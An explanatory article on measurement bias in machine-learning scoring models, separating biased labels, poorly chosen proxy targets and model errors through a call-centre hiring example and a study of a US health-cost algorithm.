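# Measurement bias in machine-learning models, and how it differs from choosing a proxy target

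## How a model turns a trait into a score

Measurement bias is a systematic error in a score that affects one group of people differently from another. Two job applicants with the same ability may get different scores because the scoring software handles one applicant's accent badly. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, developed the idea for school exams and personality questionnaires. It now matters for machine learning because many organisations use predictive models to score people on qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at a job or need for medical care.

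A model can match its training data and still measure a trait badly. Sometimes its developers trained it to predict a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the trait, but the proxy measures something different. Sometimes the proxy is reasonable, but members of one group still score lower than equally able members of another. Discussions of "biased algorithms" often treat these faults as one, but they need different fixes. The first requires a better proxy, while the second requires correcting the source of the measurement error, such as a garbled transcript.

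Suppose a call centre wants to hire people who are good at customer service. It has video recordings of its current staff's job interviews, and a supervisor rated each employee from 1 to 5 after a year on the job. The company trains a model to predict the rating from the recording, then uses it to score new applicants and invites the high scorers to a final interview. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) built a research version of this method from mock interviews with 511 college students, and they describe each stage in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*.

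### From the trait to the decision

Eight steps lie between an applicant's skill and the company's decision. At each of them the company observes something and assumes something else.

| Step | In the call-centre example | What the company observes | What the company assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Skill at customer service | Nothing directly | People have more or less of one such skill |
| Target | Supervisor's rating after a year | Which quantity it chose to predict | Ratings rise and fall with skill |
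| Label | One employee's rating, say 4 | The number on file | Another fair supervisor would have given a 4 |
| Behaviour | Answers to interview questions | The recording | Conduct in an interview resembles conduct with callers |
| Computed inputs | Word counts, loudness, facial movements | The numbers that the software produces | The software works equally well on everyone |
| Trained model | A rule that links inputs to ratings | Its predictions for staff left out of the training | The rule also holds for applicants |
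| Score | An applicant's predicted rating, say 3.8 | The number | A 3.8 stands for the same skill whoever gets it |
| Decision | A final interview for scores above 3.5 | Who gets an invitation | The cut-off separates people who can do the job from people who cannot |

The trait is what psychologists call a construct, an abstraction that people infer from conduct, like conscientiousness or intelligence. No file holds anyone's true skill, so the company has to pick a target it has on record. It picked supervisor ratings, but it could have picked calls handled per hour or how long people stayed. The choice of target matters. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that equates "employee quality" with a person's average salary over the last three years, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into its definition of quality.

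Machine-learning papers usually call the labels "ground truth", an unfortunate name. Tay, Woo and colleagues point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that the phrase means only the data a model has to predict, which have all the usual problems of data. In the study by Booth and colleagues, at least three trained raters watched each student's videos and rated the student's personality, apparent intellect and hireability. The researchers used the average ratings as labels, which therefore measure how a person came across on video. The call centre's labels are closer to the trait because they come from people who saw the work itself, but each is one supervisor's opinion, with no averaging to reduce individual error.

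Tay and colleagues note that people who want a job present themselves with care, so the personality they show in a recorded, high-stakes interview overlaps only partly with the one their coworkers see every day. Software then converts the recording into numbers. In the mock interviews, students answered six questions in clips of one to three minutes, and a speech-recognition service transcribed their answers. The researchers computed about 7,877 inputs from each student's clips: some 7,500 counts and categories of words and phrases, 125 measures of the voice, and 250 measures of the face and body. Each input comes from a small measuring procedure with its own errors, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, advise developers to think of creating inputs as measurement.

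Training means searching for a rule that turns the inputs into something close to the labels. In the simplest version the rule is a weighted sum,

predicted rating = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where each x is an input and the algorithm chooses the weights β. Booth and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. With 7,877 inputs and only 511 people, an algorithm can find rules that fit the training labels by coincidence. Developers guard against this by holding some people back. Booth and colleagues split their students into five parts and tested each model on students whose labels had played no role in its training. The agreement between predictions and labels for such people is the held-out accuracy, and it is the figure that developers most often report.

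The score is separate from the decision. Raising the company's cut-off from 3.5 to 4 changes who gets a final interview but doesn't change anyone's score.

### The measurement model

The chain contains a good many assumptions, and most developers never write them down. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, propose that they should, using a tool from the social sciences called a measurement model: a statistical statement of how an unobservable trait relates to observable data. They start with a person's height, where the idea is easy to see. If h is the true height and someone measures it several times with a ruler, then the nth measurement is

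ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error on that occasion. When the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements closes in on h. When they are not, it doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach mention heights that people report on dating websites: men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Here the error depends on gender, and averaging over thousands of profiles leaves it in place.

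When a trait can't be measured directly, the model needs a further link. Suppose an agency uses income, i, to stand in for socioeconomic status, s. It assumes that status equals income (s = i) and that its records show income without error (î = i). Together, these assumptions give s = î, so the agency treats recorded income as a person's status. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The first fails for an artist with a large fortune and little income, even if the records are accurate. The second failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system, although income may have been a sensible thing to measure. The system added up the wages paid in over a rolling month, so a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

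The same notation fits the call centre. Let t be an employee's skill, expressed on the rating scale, and r the rating, so that r = t + e, where e is whatever the supervisor's rating adds or leaves out. A model that minimises its average squared error ends up predicting, for each set of inputs x, the average rating of people with those inputs:

E[r | x] = E[t | x] + E[e | x].

The last term determines whether the model reproduces supervisors' errors. If those errors are unrelated to anything in the recordings, the term is zero on average, and the model's predictions may be steadier than one supervisor's judgement. But if supervisors deduct half a point for a foreign accent, the trained model will reproduce the penalty, because the accent is audible in the recordings and the penalty is therefore predictable from the inputs.

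Tay and colleagues regard a trained model as an unusual kind of measurement model. A psychologist who builds a questionnaire treats the trait as something underlying the answers and estimates it from their pattern across many questions. A machine-learning developer instead fits the model to a recorded label and uses that label in place of the trait.

### What accuracy on held-out labels leaves open

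Suppose two employees both have a true skill of 4, but one is rated 4 and the other, who has a foreign accent, is rated 3.5. A model that predicts 4 and 3.5 matches the ratings exactly, while a model that predicts 4 for both is off by half a point on the second employee. A developer who compares the two models on held-out accuracy will discard the one that measured skill correctly. Testing on held-out people protects against coincidences in the training data, but not against a systematic fault in the labels, because the held-out labels have the same fault.

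Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Hardt and Recht observe that a model with more data gets better at capturing a flawed target. They also describe an employer who has a perfect forecast of the hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a threshold. This rule still works against people who are likely to take parental leave, even though the employer offers it.

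Held-out accuracy is still useful, because a model that cannot predict its own labels is unlikely to be a good measure of what they stand for, unless the labels are very poor. But showing that a model measures the skill, and doesn't just predict the rating, takes separate evidence about the ratings.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the consistency of a score when nothing relevant to the trait has changed. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes it as consistency when the testing procedure is repeated, and adds that no examinee is completely consistent. An applicant who records the same interview on Tuesday and again on Thursday should get nearly the same score. Jacobs and Wallach cite an unreliable model that rated teachers by their students' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York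 teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching ability is unlikely to have changed that much.

Booth and colleagues report a reliability of 0.67 for the averaged ratings used as labels in the mock interviews, which means that about two thirds of the variation in the labels came from differences between students and the rest from disagreement among raters. If that disagreement is pure noise, even a model that recovered the raters' shared judgement perfectly would correlate with the labels at only about 0.82, the square root of 0.67. High reliability is no evidence against bias, because raters who share a prejudice also agree with one another.

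Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the trait. Specialists still disagree about the wider term, validity, and Bandalos (2018) writes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. The usual reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last issued in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other bodies. A joint committee has been revising it. The *Standards* define validity for a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the call centre's score might be valid for choosing whom to interview but not for setting pay.

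Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and look for seven kinds of evidence. For the call centre, they would ask whether the scores look plausible (face validity) and whether the rating covers the whole skill or only the parts a supervisor sees (content validity). Scores should agree with an established measure, perhaps a test with actors posing as callers (convergent validity), and should not track unrelated things such as the quality of an applicant's webcam (discriminant validity). They should help predict relevant facts not used to build the model, such as later customer complaints (predictive validity), and should support what researchers already have reason to believe about the skill (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns how the company's use of the scores affects people. Some of these checks need statistics, while others need mostly thought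 and some knowledge of call centres.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that matters, such as job performance. Some traditions treat it as part of construct validity and others as separate. People easily confuse it with held-out accuracy, and the two are close when the model's target is itself a job outcome. For example, a model that predicts next year's supervisor ratings has criterion validity for an employer who cares about the ratings themselves. An employer who cares about skill needs an outcome that doesn't come from the supervisors. A score can also predict well and still be biased. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), a study of automated interview scoring, cites extensive evidence that structured interviews, with standard questions and grading, predict job performance better than unstructured ones. It also counts human bias in interviews as a source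 of measurement error.

A score is calibrated when, among people who get a certain score, the average outcome equals that score. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a score R, this means P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r. If the company's model gave each applicant a probability of earning a 4 or better, and those probabilities were calibrated, 70% of the applicants given 0.7 would earn it. The supervisors assign the ratings, so a score can be perfectly calibrated even when the ratings are prejudiced.

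### Why a gap in average scores is not yet bias

Suppose the model gives older applicants an average score of 3.9 and younger ones 3.5. The gap may come from a fault in the measurement, or older applicants may be more skilled on average because more of them have done the work before. Booth and colleagues use height as an example. A tape measure that shows men are taller than women on average isn't biased, but one that showed no difference would be. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores*, a 2025 statement from the National Council on Measurement in Education, compares critics who blame a test for reflecting unequal schooling to people who blame a thermometer for global warming. Both works quote the *Standards*, which state that differences in group outcomes don't in themselves show bias but should lead to closer scrutiny of the test.

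The comparisons with tape measures and thermometers are logically sound, but people already trust those instruments, while a model's accuracy is usually in dispute. Nobody has an independent measure of customer-service skill to check the model's scores against, and the labels may contain the same error as the scores. The gap between 3.9 and 3.5 therefore doesn't show whether the model is biased, and the company has to trace the cause back through the steps that produced the scores. The gap may also matter whatever its cause, since large differences in selection rates can have legal consequences.

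Equal averages don't prove that a model is unbiased either. Tay and colleagues describe a form of bias in which errors at the top and bottom of the scale cancel out. Suppose native speakers and second-language speakers have the same spread of skill, centred on 50 out of 100, and the model scores native speakers exactly right. For second-language speakers, poor transcripts give the model little information, and its scores shrink halfway towards 50. A second-language speaker with a skill of 20 then gets 35, and one with a skill of 80 gets 65. Both groups still average 50. But if the company sets its cut-off at 70, it invites a native speaker with a skill of 80 and turns away an equally skilled second-language speaker.

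## How measurement bias differs from choosing a proxy target

Psychometricians define measurement bias by comparing people from different groups who have the same level of a trait. To compare it with faults that people confuse with it, this section uses T for the trait, Y for the label, S for the model's score and G for a person's group. In the call centre, T is skill at customer service, Y is a supervisor's rating, and S is the rating the model predicts.

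### Four definitions

A target mismatch exists when Y means something other than T. This is a claim about what the numbers mean, so no formula captures it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted an algorithm to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. The target it used was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

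Not every target is a proxy. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct their targets, describes some who predicted future events, as in ten-year cardiovascular risk, and others who scored a present quality, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing. A doctor who wants to know which patients will have a heart attack can use recorded heart attacks as the target, because they closely match what the doctor wants to predict. Authenticity is not directly recorded, so someone has to choose a proxy for it.

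Label bias is a difference between groups in the labels of people with the same level of the trait:

E[Y | T = t, G = a] ≠ E[Y | T = t, G = b] for some level t.

The left side is the average label among members of group a whose trait is at level t. Supervisors who give people lower ratings for foreign accents produce label bias. The choice of target can also produce label bias, even when every record is correct. Many US health algorithms predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had poorer access to care. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe both sources of bias in crime data. Developers use arrests as a proxy for crimes, although police watch some communities more closely than others, and some places also record arrests less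 accurately.

Machine-learning measurement bias (MLMB) concerns the step from label to score. Tay and colleagues define it as "differential functioning" of a trained model, meaning that the model works differently for different groups. People with the same label may get different average scores depending on their group,

E[S | Y = y, G = a] ≠ E[S | Y = y, G = b],

or the model may predict the labels more accurately for one group than for another. For example, the scores might correlate at 0.6 with the ratings of native speakers but at only 0.3 with those of second-language speakers, even if neither group scores too high on average.

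Measurement bias covers the whole distance from trait to score:

E[S | T = t, G = a] ≠ E[S | T = t, G = b].

A company can check only one of the three inequalities, the one for MLMB, with the data it already holds, because the other two contain T, which those data don't include.

### How the gaps add up

Suppose that groups A and B have the same spread of skill, on a scale from 0 to 100. At any level of skill, members of group B get labels that are d points lower than those of group A. At any given label, the model scores members of group B a further m points lower. If the average label in group A at skill t is g(t), and the model gives group A scores equal to their labels, then the average scores are

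group A: g(t)  
group B: g(t) − d − m.

The score gap at equal skill is therefore d + m, the label gap plus the model gap. The function g describes how closely the target follows skill. For a perfect target, g(t) = t, and for a target unrelated to skill, g is constant.

The table shows two people with a skill of 70, one from each group, under four versions of the model. In the version with an unrelated target, the call centre trained the model to predict how often employees attend company social events.

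| Version | Average labels (A, B) | Average scores (A, B) | Score gap at equal skill | Does a check against the labels raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target unrelated to skill, same for both groups | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 0 | No |
| Label 5 points too low for B, copied perfectly | 70, 65 | 70, 65 | 5 | No |
| Fair label, model takes 5 points off B | 70, 70 | 70, 65 | 5 | Yes |
| Label 5 points too low for B, model adds 5 back | 70, 65 | 70, 70 | 0 | Yes |

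The check detects a gap that the model adds to fair labels, but it misses one that the model copies from biased labels, because scores and labels then agree exactly in both groups. With a cut-off of 68, the company would still invite the applicant from group A and reject the equally skilled one from group B.

The social-events model has no measurement bias, because people with the same skill get the same average score whatever their group. The score is still useless for hiring, and comparing groups can't reveal this because the target is equally unsuitable for both. Target mismatch and measurement bias can each occur without the other.

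When the gaps cancel, the check raises an alarm even though equally skilled people get equal scores, and a developer who responds by removing the model gap will introduce a five-point bias. The gaps could cancel by chance or by design. Tay and colleagues note that researchers sometimes build different models for different groups to compensate for biased data, but they still count this as a form of bias because it measures people by different standards. They also point out that in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits norming scores separately by race or sex in selection, so an employer there can't add five points to one group's scores.

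This arithmetic simplifies real data. A gap may grow or shrink along the scale, as it did with the poor transcripts of second-language speakers, and the groups may differ in average skill. If they do, even random noise in the labels can produce a false sign of bias. Suppose group A averages 60 in skill and group B 50, supervisors are fair, and two thirds of the variation in ratings within each group reflects skill. If skill and noise both follow a bell curve, people with a rating of 70 have an average skill of about 67 in group A and 63 in group B, because luck contributes more, on average, to that rating in group B. Among people with the same rating, a model that scored everyone's skill exactly would therefore score group A more than three points higher on average than group B.

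### Using a doubtful label as the standard

Tay and colleagues know that their definition uses the label as its standard, although the label is itself an observed score. Their test therefore shows whether a model magnifies or shrinks the group differences in the labels. If the labels exaggerate group differences in skill, a model that reproduces the exaggeration passes the test.

Their paper is not quite consistent on this point. It lists biased labels among the sources of MLMB, although by its own definition a model that copies a biased label perfectly has none. This is partly because the definition refers to people with the same "ground-truth level for the underlying construct of interest", which confuses the label with the trait it stands for. The natural reading is that biased labels cause measurement bias in the final score, whether or not the model adds MLMB of its own.

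Tay and colleagues recommend testing the labels first, because bias can pass from one stage to the next, and a check at any stage depends on having resolved the problems before it. When the labels come from a personality questionnaire, researchers can use established statistical tests to see whether its questions work the same way for different groups. When researchers can't run such tests, Tay and colleagues suggest choosing a questionnaire that earlier studies have found to work the same way for the groups in question, and they name two that have passed for men and women. When the labels come from human raters, they recommend training the raters, giving them all the same procedure, and averaging the ratings of several people with different backgrounds.

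This advice suits questionnaires better than it suits the call centre. The standard tests examine patterns across many questions, but the call centre has only a single rating from a single supervisor. To follow the advice, the company would need more ratings or a different kind of evidence about skill. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling in general as a measurement process, in which each label reflects both the quality of interest and the cognitive, contextual and social factors that shape how people express it, which implies that labels need the same scrutiny as scores.

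Tay and colleagues answer the objection that testing never ends because any standard for checking the labels needs checking too. If nobody could ever establish that a label was free of bias, or nearly so, they argue, psychologists would have to give up comparing groups altogether, which they find untenable. This argument doesn't show that any particular supervisor's ratings are unbiased, and they agree that researchers have to examine each measure case by case. They also assume that the developer has chosen a suitable construct. Their framework doesn't cover whether the call centre should predict ratings, call times or something else, so the social-events model could pass every stage.

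### The dispute over terms

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide written mainly for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) divide biased algorithms into those that aim at the right target but miss it for underserved groups and those that aim at the wrong target. Their example of the first kind is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. It performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers had relied mostly on white ones. Their example of the second is the prediction of health costs. They call the resulting harm "label choice bias" and found it far more common than the first kind in their work with dozens of organisations. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, also call this mechanism distinct from others in the literature, and harder to detect.

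Obermeyer and colleagues add that label choice bias is related to what the literature calls "measurement bias". A psychometrician would be more likely to use that term for the oximeter's error, because the device gives different readings for people with the same blood oxygen. So the term can refer to either side of their division, depending on who uses it.

Machine-learning researchers use "measurement bias" in at least two further ways. Suresh and Guttag extend it to both the choice and the recording of data, for inputs as well as labels. Under their definition, it occurs when a college reduces "successful student" to grade point average, and also when a factory monitors one group of workers more closely and so records more of their errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to faulty inputs and keeps label bias separate. In its example, a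 model uses "days worked in the past three years" to represent job stability, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) has a similar category, "measurement selection bias", for the choice and measurement of inputs.

Papers also define "label bias" differently. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* defines it as measurement error in the dependent variable, the outcome a model predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines it as using a biased proxy target in place of the ideal one, which is close to what Obermeyer and colleagues mean by label choice bias.

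Jacobs and Wallach treat choosing an observable quantity to represent a trait as part of measuring it, so they count a poor choice of target as a measurement failure, not a separate category of problem. They analyse the health-cost algorithms as a failure of construct validity, and find problems with content validity, discriminant validity and predictive validity.

The disagreement is largely about where measurement begins. Predicting costs instead of needs is a measurement error if measurement begins when someone decides what to record, but an earlier mistake if it begins after that decision. Both definitions are coherent. With the broad one, a developer who works through all of Jacobs and Wallach's checks needn't know in advance which fault to look for. The narrow one is more useful for assigning repairs, because engineers can improve a transcript on their own, while changing the target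 requires the organisation to reconsider what it wants.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" causes similar confusion. Its most relevant meaning here is a stand-in for the trait, as supervisor ratings are for skill.

A proxy can also stand in for a target that somebody could record but hasn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates traits that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that only practical barriers keep organisations from measuring, such as detailed health needs. If the call centre can't wait a year for its ratings, it might train the model on ratings from the third month. It can later compare these with the one-year ratings, but it can never compare either set with skill itself.

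In debates about discrimination, a "proxy" usually means a variable that stands in for group membership. Coston cites Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges. The college's name was a proxy for gender, and it was an input to the model, not its target. Coston, however, calls race and gender themselves "impermissible proxies" when a model turns out to predict them instead of the intended outcome.

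Auditors who have no record of people's race also use proxies, such as surnames and addresses, to estimate it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the gaps such an audit reports are mixtures of the true ones. Suppose group B actually scores five points below group A on average, but 10% of the people the auditor assigns to A belong to B, and 20% of those assigned to B belong to A. If these mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the audit will show a gap of only 3.5 points. The proxy distorts the measurement of bias even if the model doesn't use it.

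A complaint that a model "relies on a proxy" could therefore concern its target, its inputs or the audit of its results.

### Telling the faults apart, and repairing them

Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects data on more women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings used as a proxy for actual qualifications.

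To find a target mismatch, someone has to say what the score is for. Obermeyer and colleagues advise asking which decision an algorithm supports, stating what an ideal algorithm would predict, and comparing that with the variable it actually predicts. They warn that basic checks on the existing target will not reveal a mismatch. In their health example, the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, so checking those predictions would have given false reassurance.

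Statistics can help once people have named some alternatives. Coston proposes a test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. The analyst recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison, then compares the prediction errors person by person. To demonstrate the test on law school data, Coston trained a model on admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The model's scores correlated at 0.22 with first-year grades and 0.39 with race. The model passed the test for gender but not for race.

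That result is a warning, but it doesn't prove there is a problem. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive because the sample may just have been too small to show a difference, and 93% of the students in the data were white. Even a clear failure wouldn't show whether the target was wrong or the labels were biased. If more data don't settle the matter, Coston recommends re-examining what the model is supposed to predict before tuning it further.

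*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that an evaluation is more convincing when its conclusions hold for more than one proxy, such as re-arrest and failure to appear in court. But Jacobs and Wallach caution that two risk scores will probably agree if both treat arrests as crimes, and their agreement then hides the flaw they share. The call centre would therefore learn more by comparing ratings with customer complaints and test calls than by asking the same supervisor for a second rating.

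If the target is wrong, the company needs to retrain the model on a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the algorithms they retrained this way became fairer and worked better for everyone. Where no suitable variable exists, they suggest collecting new data or, failing that, suspending the algorithm.

If the target is sound but the labels are biased, the company can keep the target and measure it more accurately. It could have several trained people rate the same calls, some from recordings and others from transcripts, which hide the employee's accent. If the gap in ratings were smaller for the transcripts, that would suggest that accents had affected the supervisors' judgement. It wouldn't prove prejudice, because a transcript also hides whether callers could understand the employee. The company might then replace the supervisors' ratings with those from the trained raters.

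If the labels turn out to be sound and people with the same label still get different scores, the company can look for the problem in the model. The fix may be speech recognition that handles more accents, or training data that includes more second-language speakers. The company can then compare scores with labels again, and this time the labels are a reasonable standard.

Removing inputs is a popular fix that often doesn't address the fault. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, defends using race to predict disease and quotes the view of Obermeyer and colleagues that a model with a biased proxy target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. That is slightly too strong, because in the four-version example a model can copy the label gap only if its inputs carry information about group membership. Without that information, and with groups of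 equal size, its best prediction for people with a skill of 70 would be 67.5 in both groups. In practice, voices, faces and choice of words all carry some information about group membership, so few interview models could be free of it. No choice of inputs would fix the social-events model, which would still pick out people who like parties.

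## Choosing what to predict

Suppose the call centre's scores correlate at 0.8 with supervisor ratings, but the ratings correlate at only 0.3 with skill. The correlation between scores and skill could then be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.81. A company that knows only how well its model predicts the target therefore knows little about how well the model measures the trait.

### The arithmetic of a weak target

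Let a be the correlation between score and target, and b the correlation between target and trait. The correlation between score and trait must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

In the example, ab is 0.24 and the square root is about 0.57. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that for any a and b, some set of variables reaches each of these limits.

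*Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* derives the same range in a way that shows where the uncertainty comes from. It splits both the score and the trait into a part that rises and falls with the target and a remainder. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and trait is ab + c, where a and b are the target's correlations with the score and the trait, and c is the covariance of the two remainders. If the score is linked to skill only through the ratings, c is zero and the correlation is 0.24.

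There is no general reason to expect c to be zero. Suppose ratings depend a little on skill and a lot on how much the supervisor likes the employee, and that likeable employees are no more skilled than others. Three models could then each correlate at 0.8 with the ratings, and so look equally accurate on held-out ratings, but differ in their correlation with skill. That correlation is zero for a model that detects only likeability. It can reach 0.81 for a model that also detects skill, and can fall to −0.33 for one that gives likeable people higher scores and skilled people lower ones.

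The lower limit is above zero only when a² + b² is greater than 1. If a model correlates at 0.8 with its target, the target must therefore correlate at more than 0.6 with the trait.

A target that is harder to predict can therefore be the better choice. Suppose trained assessors grade a sample of each employee's calls, and these grades correlate at 0.6 with skill, but the model's predictions correlate at only 0.6 with the grades. If c is zero in both cases, predictions from the model trained on grades correlate at 0.36 with skill, and predictions from the model trained on ratings correlate at 0.24. A developer who chose the target by held-out accuracy would pick the ratings.

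*Measurement as Bricolage* reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, who weighed a target's validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily it would transfer to other institutions. They were flexible about validity but often had firm cut-offs for accuracy. One went ahead with a project only if the model's AUC was at least 0.7. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the new target, so the better accuracy may have meant little. This data scientist was only demonstrating a method, and would have worried more about the problem if the model were for clinical use.

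### The health-cost study

Nobody can calculate b for the call centre, because skill isn't recorded. It is easier to calculate for health, because hospitals keep diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to examine a commercial algorithm that predicted costs.

US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict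 each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs than white patients with the same score, on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, which affects a blood-sugar reading less.

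The researchers simulated how the gap affected enrolment. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group marked for automatic enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was nevertheless good at predicting cost, the task its developers had set. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

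The problem was that illness and cost were related differently for Black and white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers controlled for the specific conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

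This second comparison, of costs, is the stronger evidence. The headline result compares how sick people with equal scores are, whereas measurement bias is a difference in scores between equally sick people. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2), so imprecise scores alone could produce some of the headline gap, just as noisy ratings can produce a false sign of bias. The cost comparison doesn't have this weakness. If the count of conditions is an imprecise measure of health, Black patients should tend to be sicker than white patients with the same count, and so cost more, but they cost less.

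The researchers then trained three models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They used two thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
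|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The model that predicted chronic conditions identified almost the same share of avoidable costs as the model that predicted total costs, but it put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group.

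The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested a target that combined health with cost. Training on that target, with the same inputs and method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

National data support the finding, though less firmly. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) studied the tenth of a representative US sample with the highest healthcare costs. In 2016, this group included 7.1% of Black people and 10.7% of white people. Its Black members had slightly higher costs on average ($36,200 against $34,700) but spent almost twice as many nights in hospital (4.9 against 2.6). In the 2015 group, however, the difference in nights was small and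 Black members made slightly fewer emergency visits.

Singh and Ramamurthy also tried keeping cost as the target and reweighting the training data so that race and high cost were no longer associated. Their model then selected Black and white people at much closer rates, with a small loss of accuracy. But it still predicted spending, and they agree that measures of health would be preferable.

Comparing the cost algorithm's scores with blood tests is a form of conventional validation, and it exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true of a check against costs, but not of the comparison with blood tests.

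### What hiring targets leave out and add

Personnel psychologists call a measure of success at work a criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common criteria. Psychologists were studying the flaws in criteria long before anyone trained a model on them, and the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) identifies two main threats. Criterion deficiency means that a measure leaves out or underrepresents important parts of performance. Criterion contamination means that it picks up things that aren't part of performance. A data scientist in *Measurement as Bricolage* illustrated contamination by noting that a patient may spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff, not because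 the patient is very sick.

*Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter, divides contamination into random error and systematic bias, and notes that deficiency matters only as much as the missing parts do. Deficiency produces label bias when one group is better at the part the measure omits, and contamination produces it when the irrelevant influence favours one group.

The five targets below are common candidates for a hiring model, and each has both faults.

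| Target | What it leaves out (deficiency) | What it adds (contamination) |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Everything people did after they were hired | Recruiters' tastes and prejudices; how many jobs were open |
| Resemblance to current staff | Useful skills that current staff lack | Age, schooling and anything else that past recruitment made common |
| Supervisor ratings | Work that the supervisor doesn't see | Liking, prejudice, and how strict the supervisor is |
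| Sales | Honest advice, help to colleagues, customers who later cancel | Territory, shift and season |
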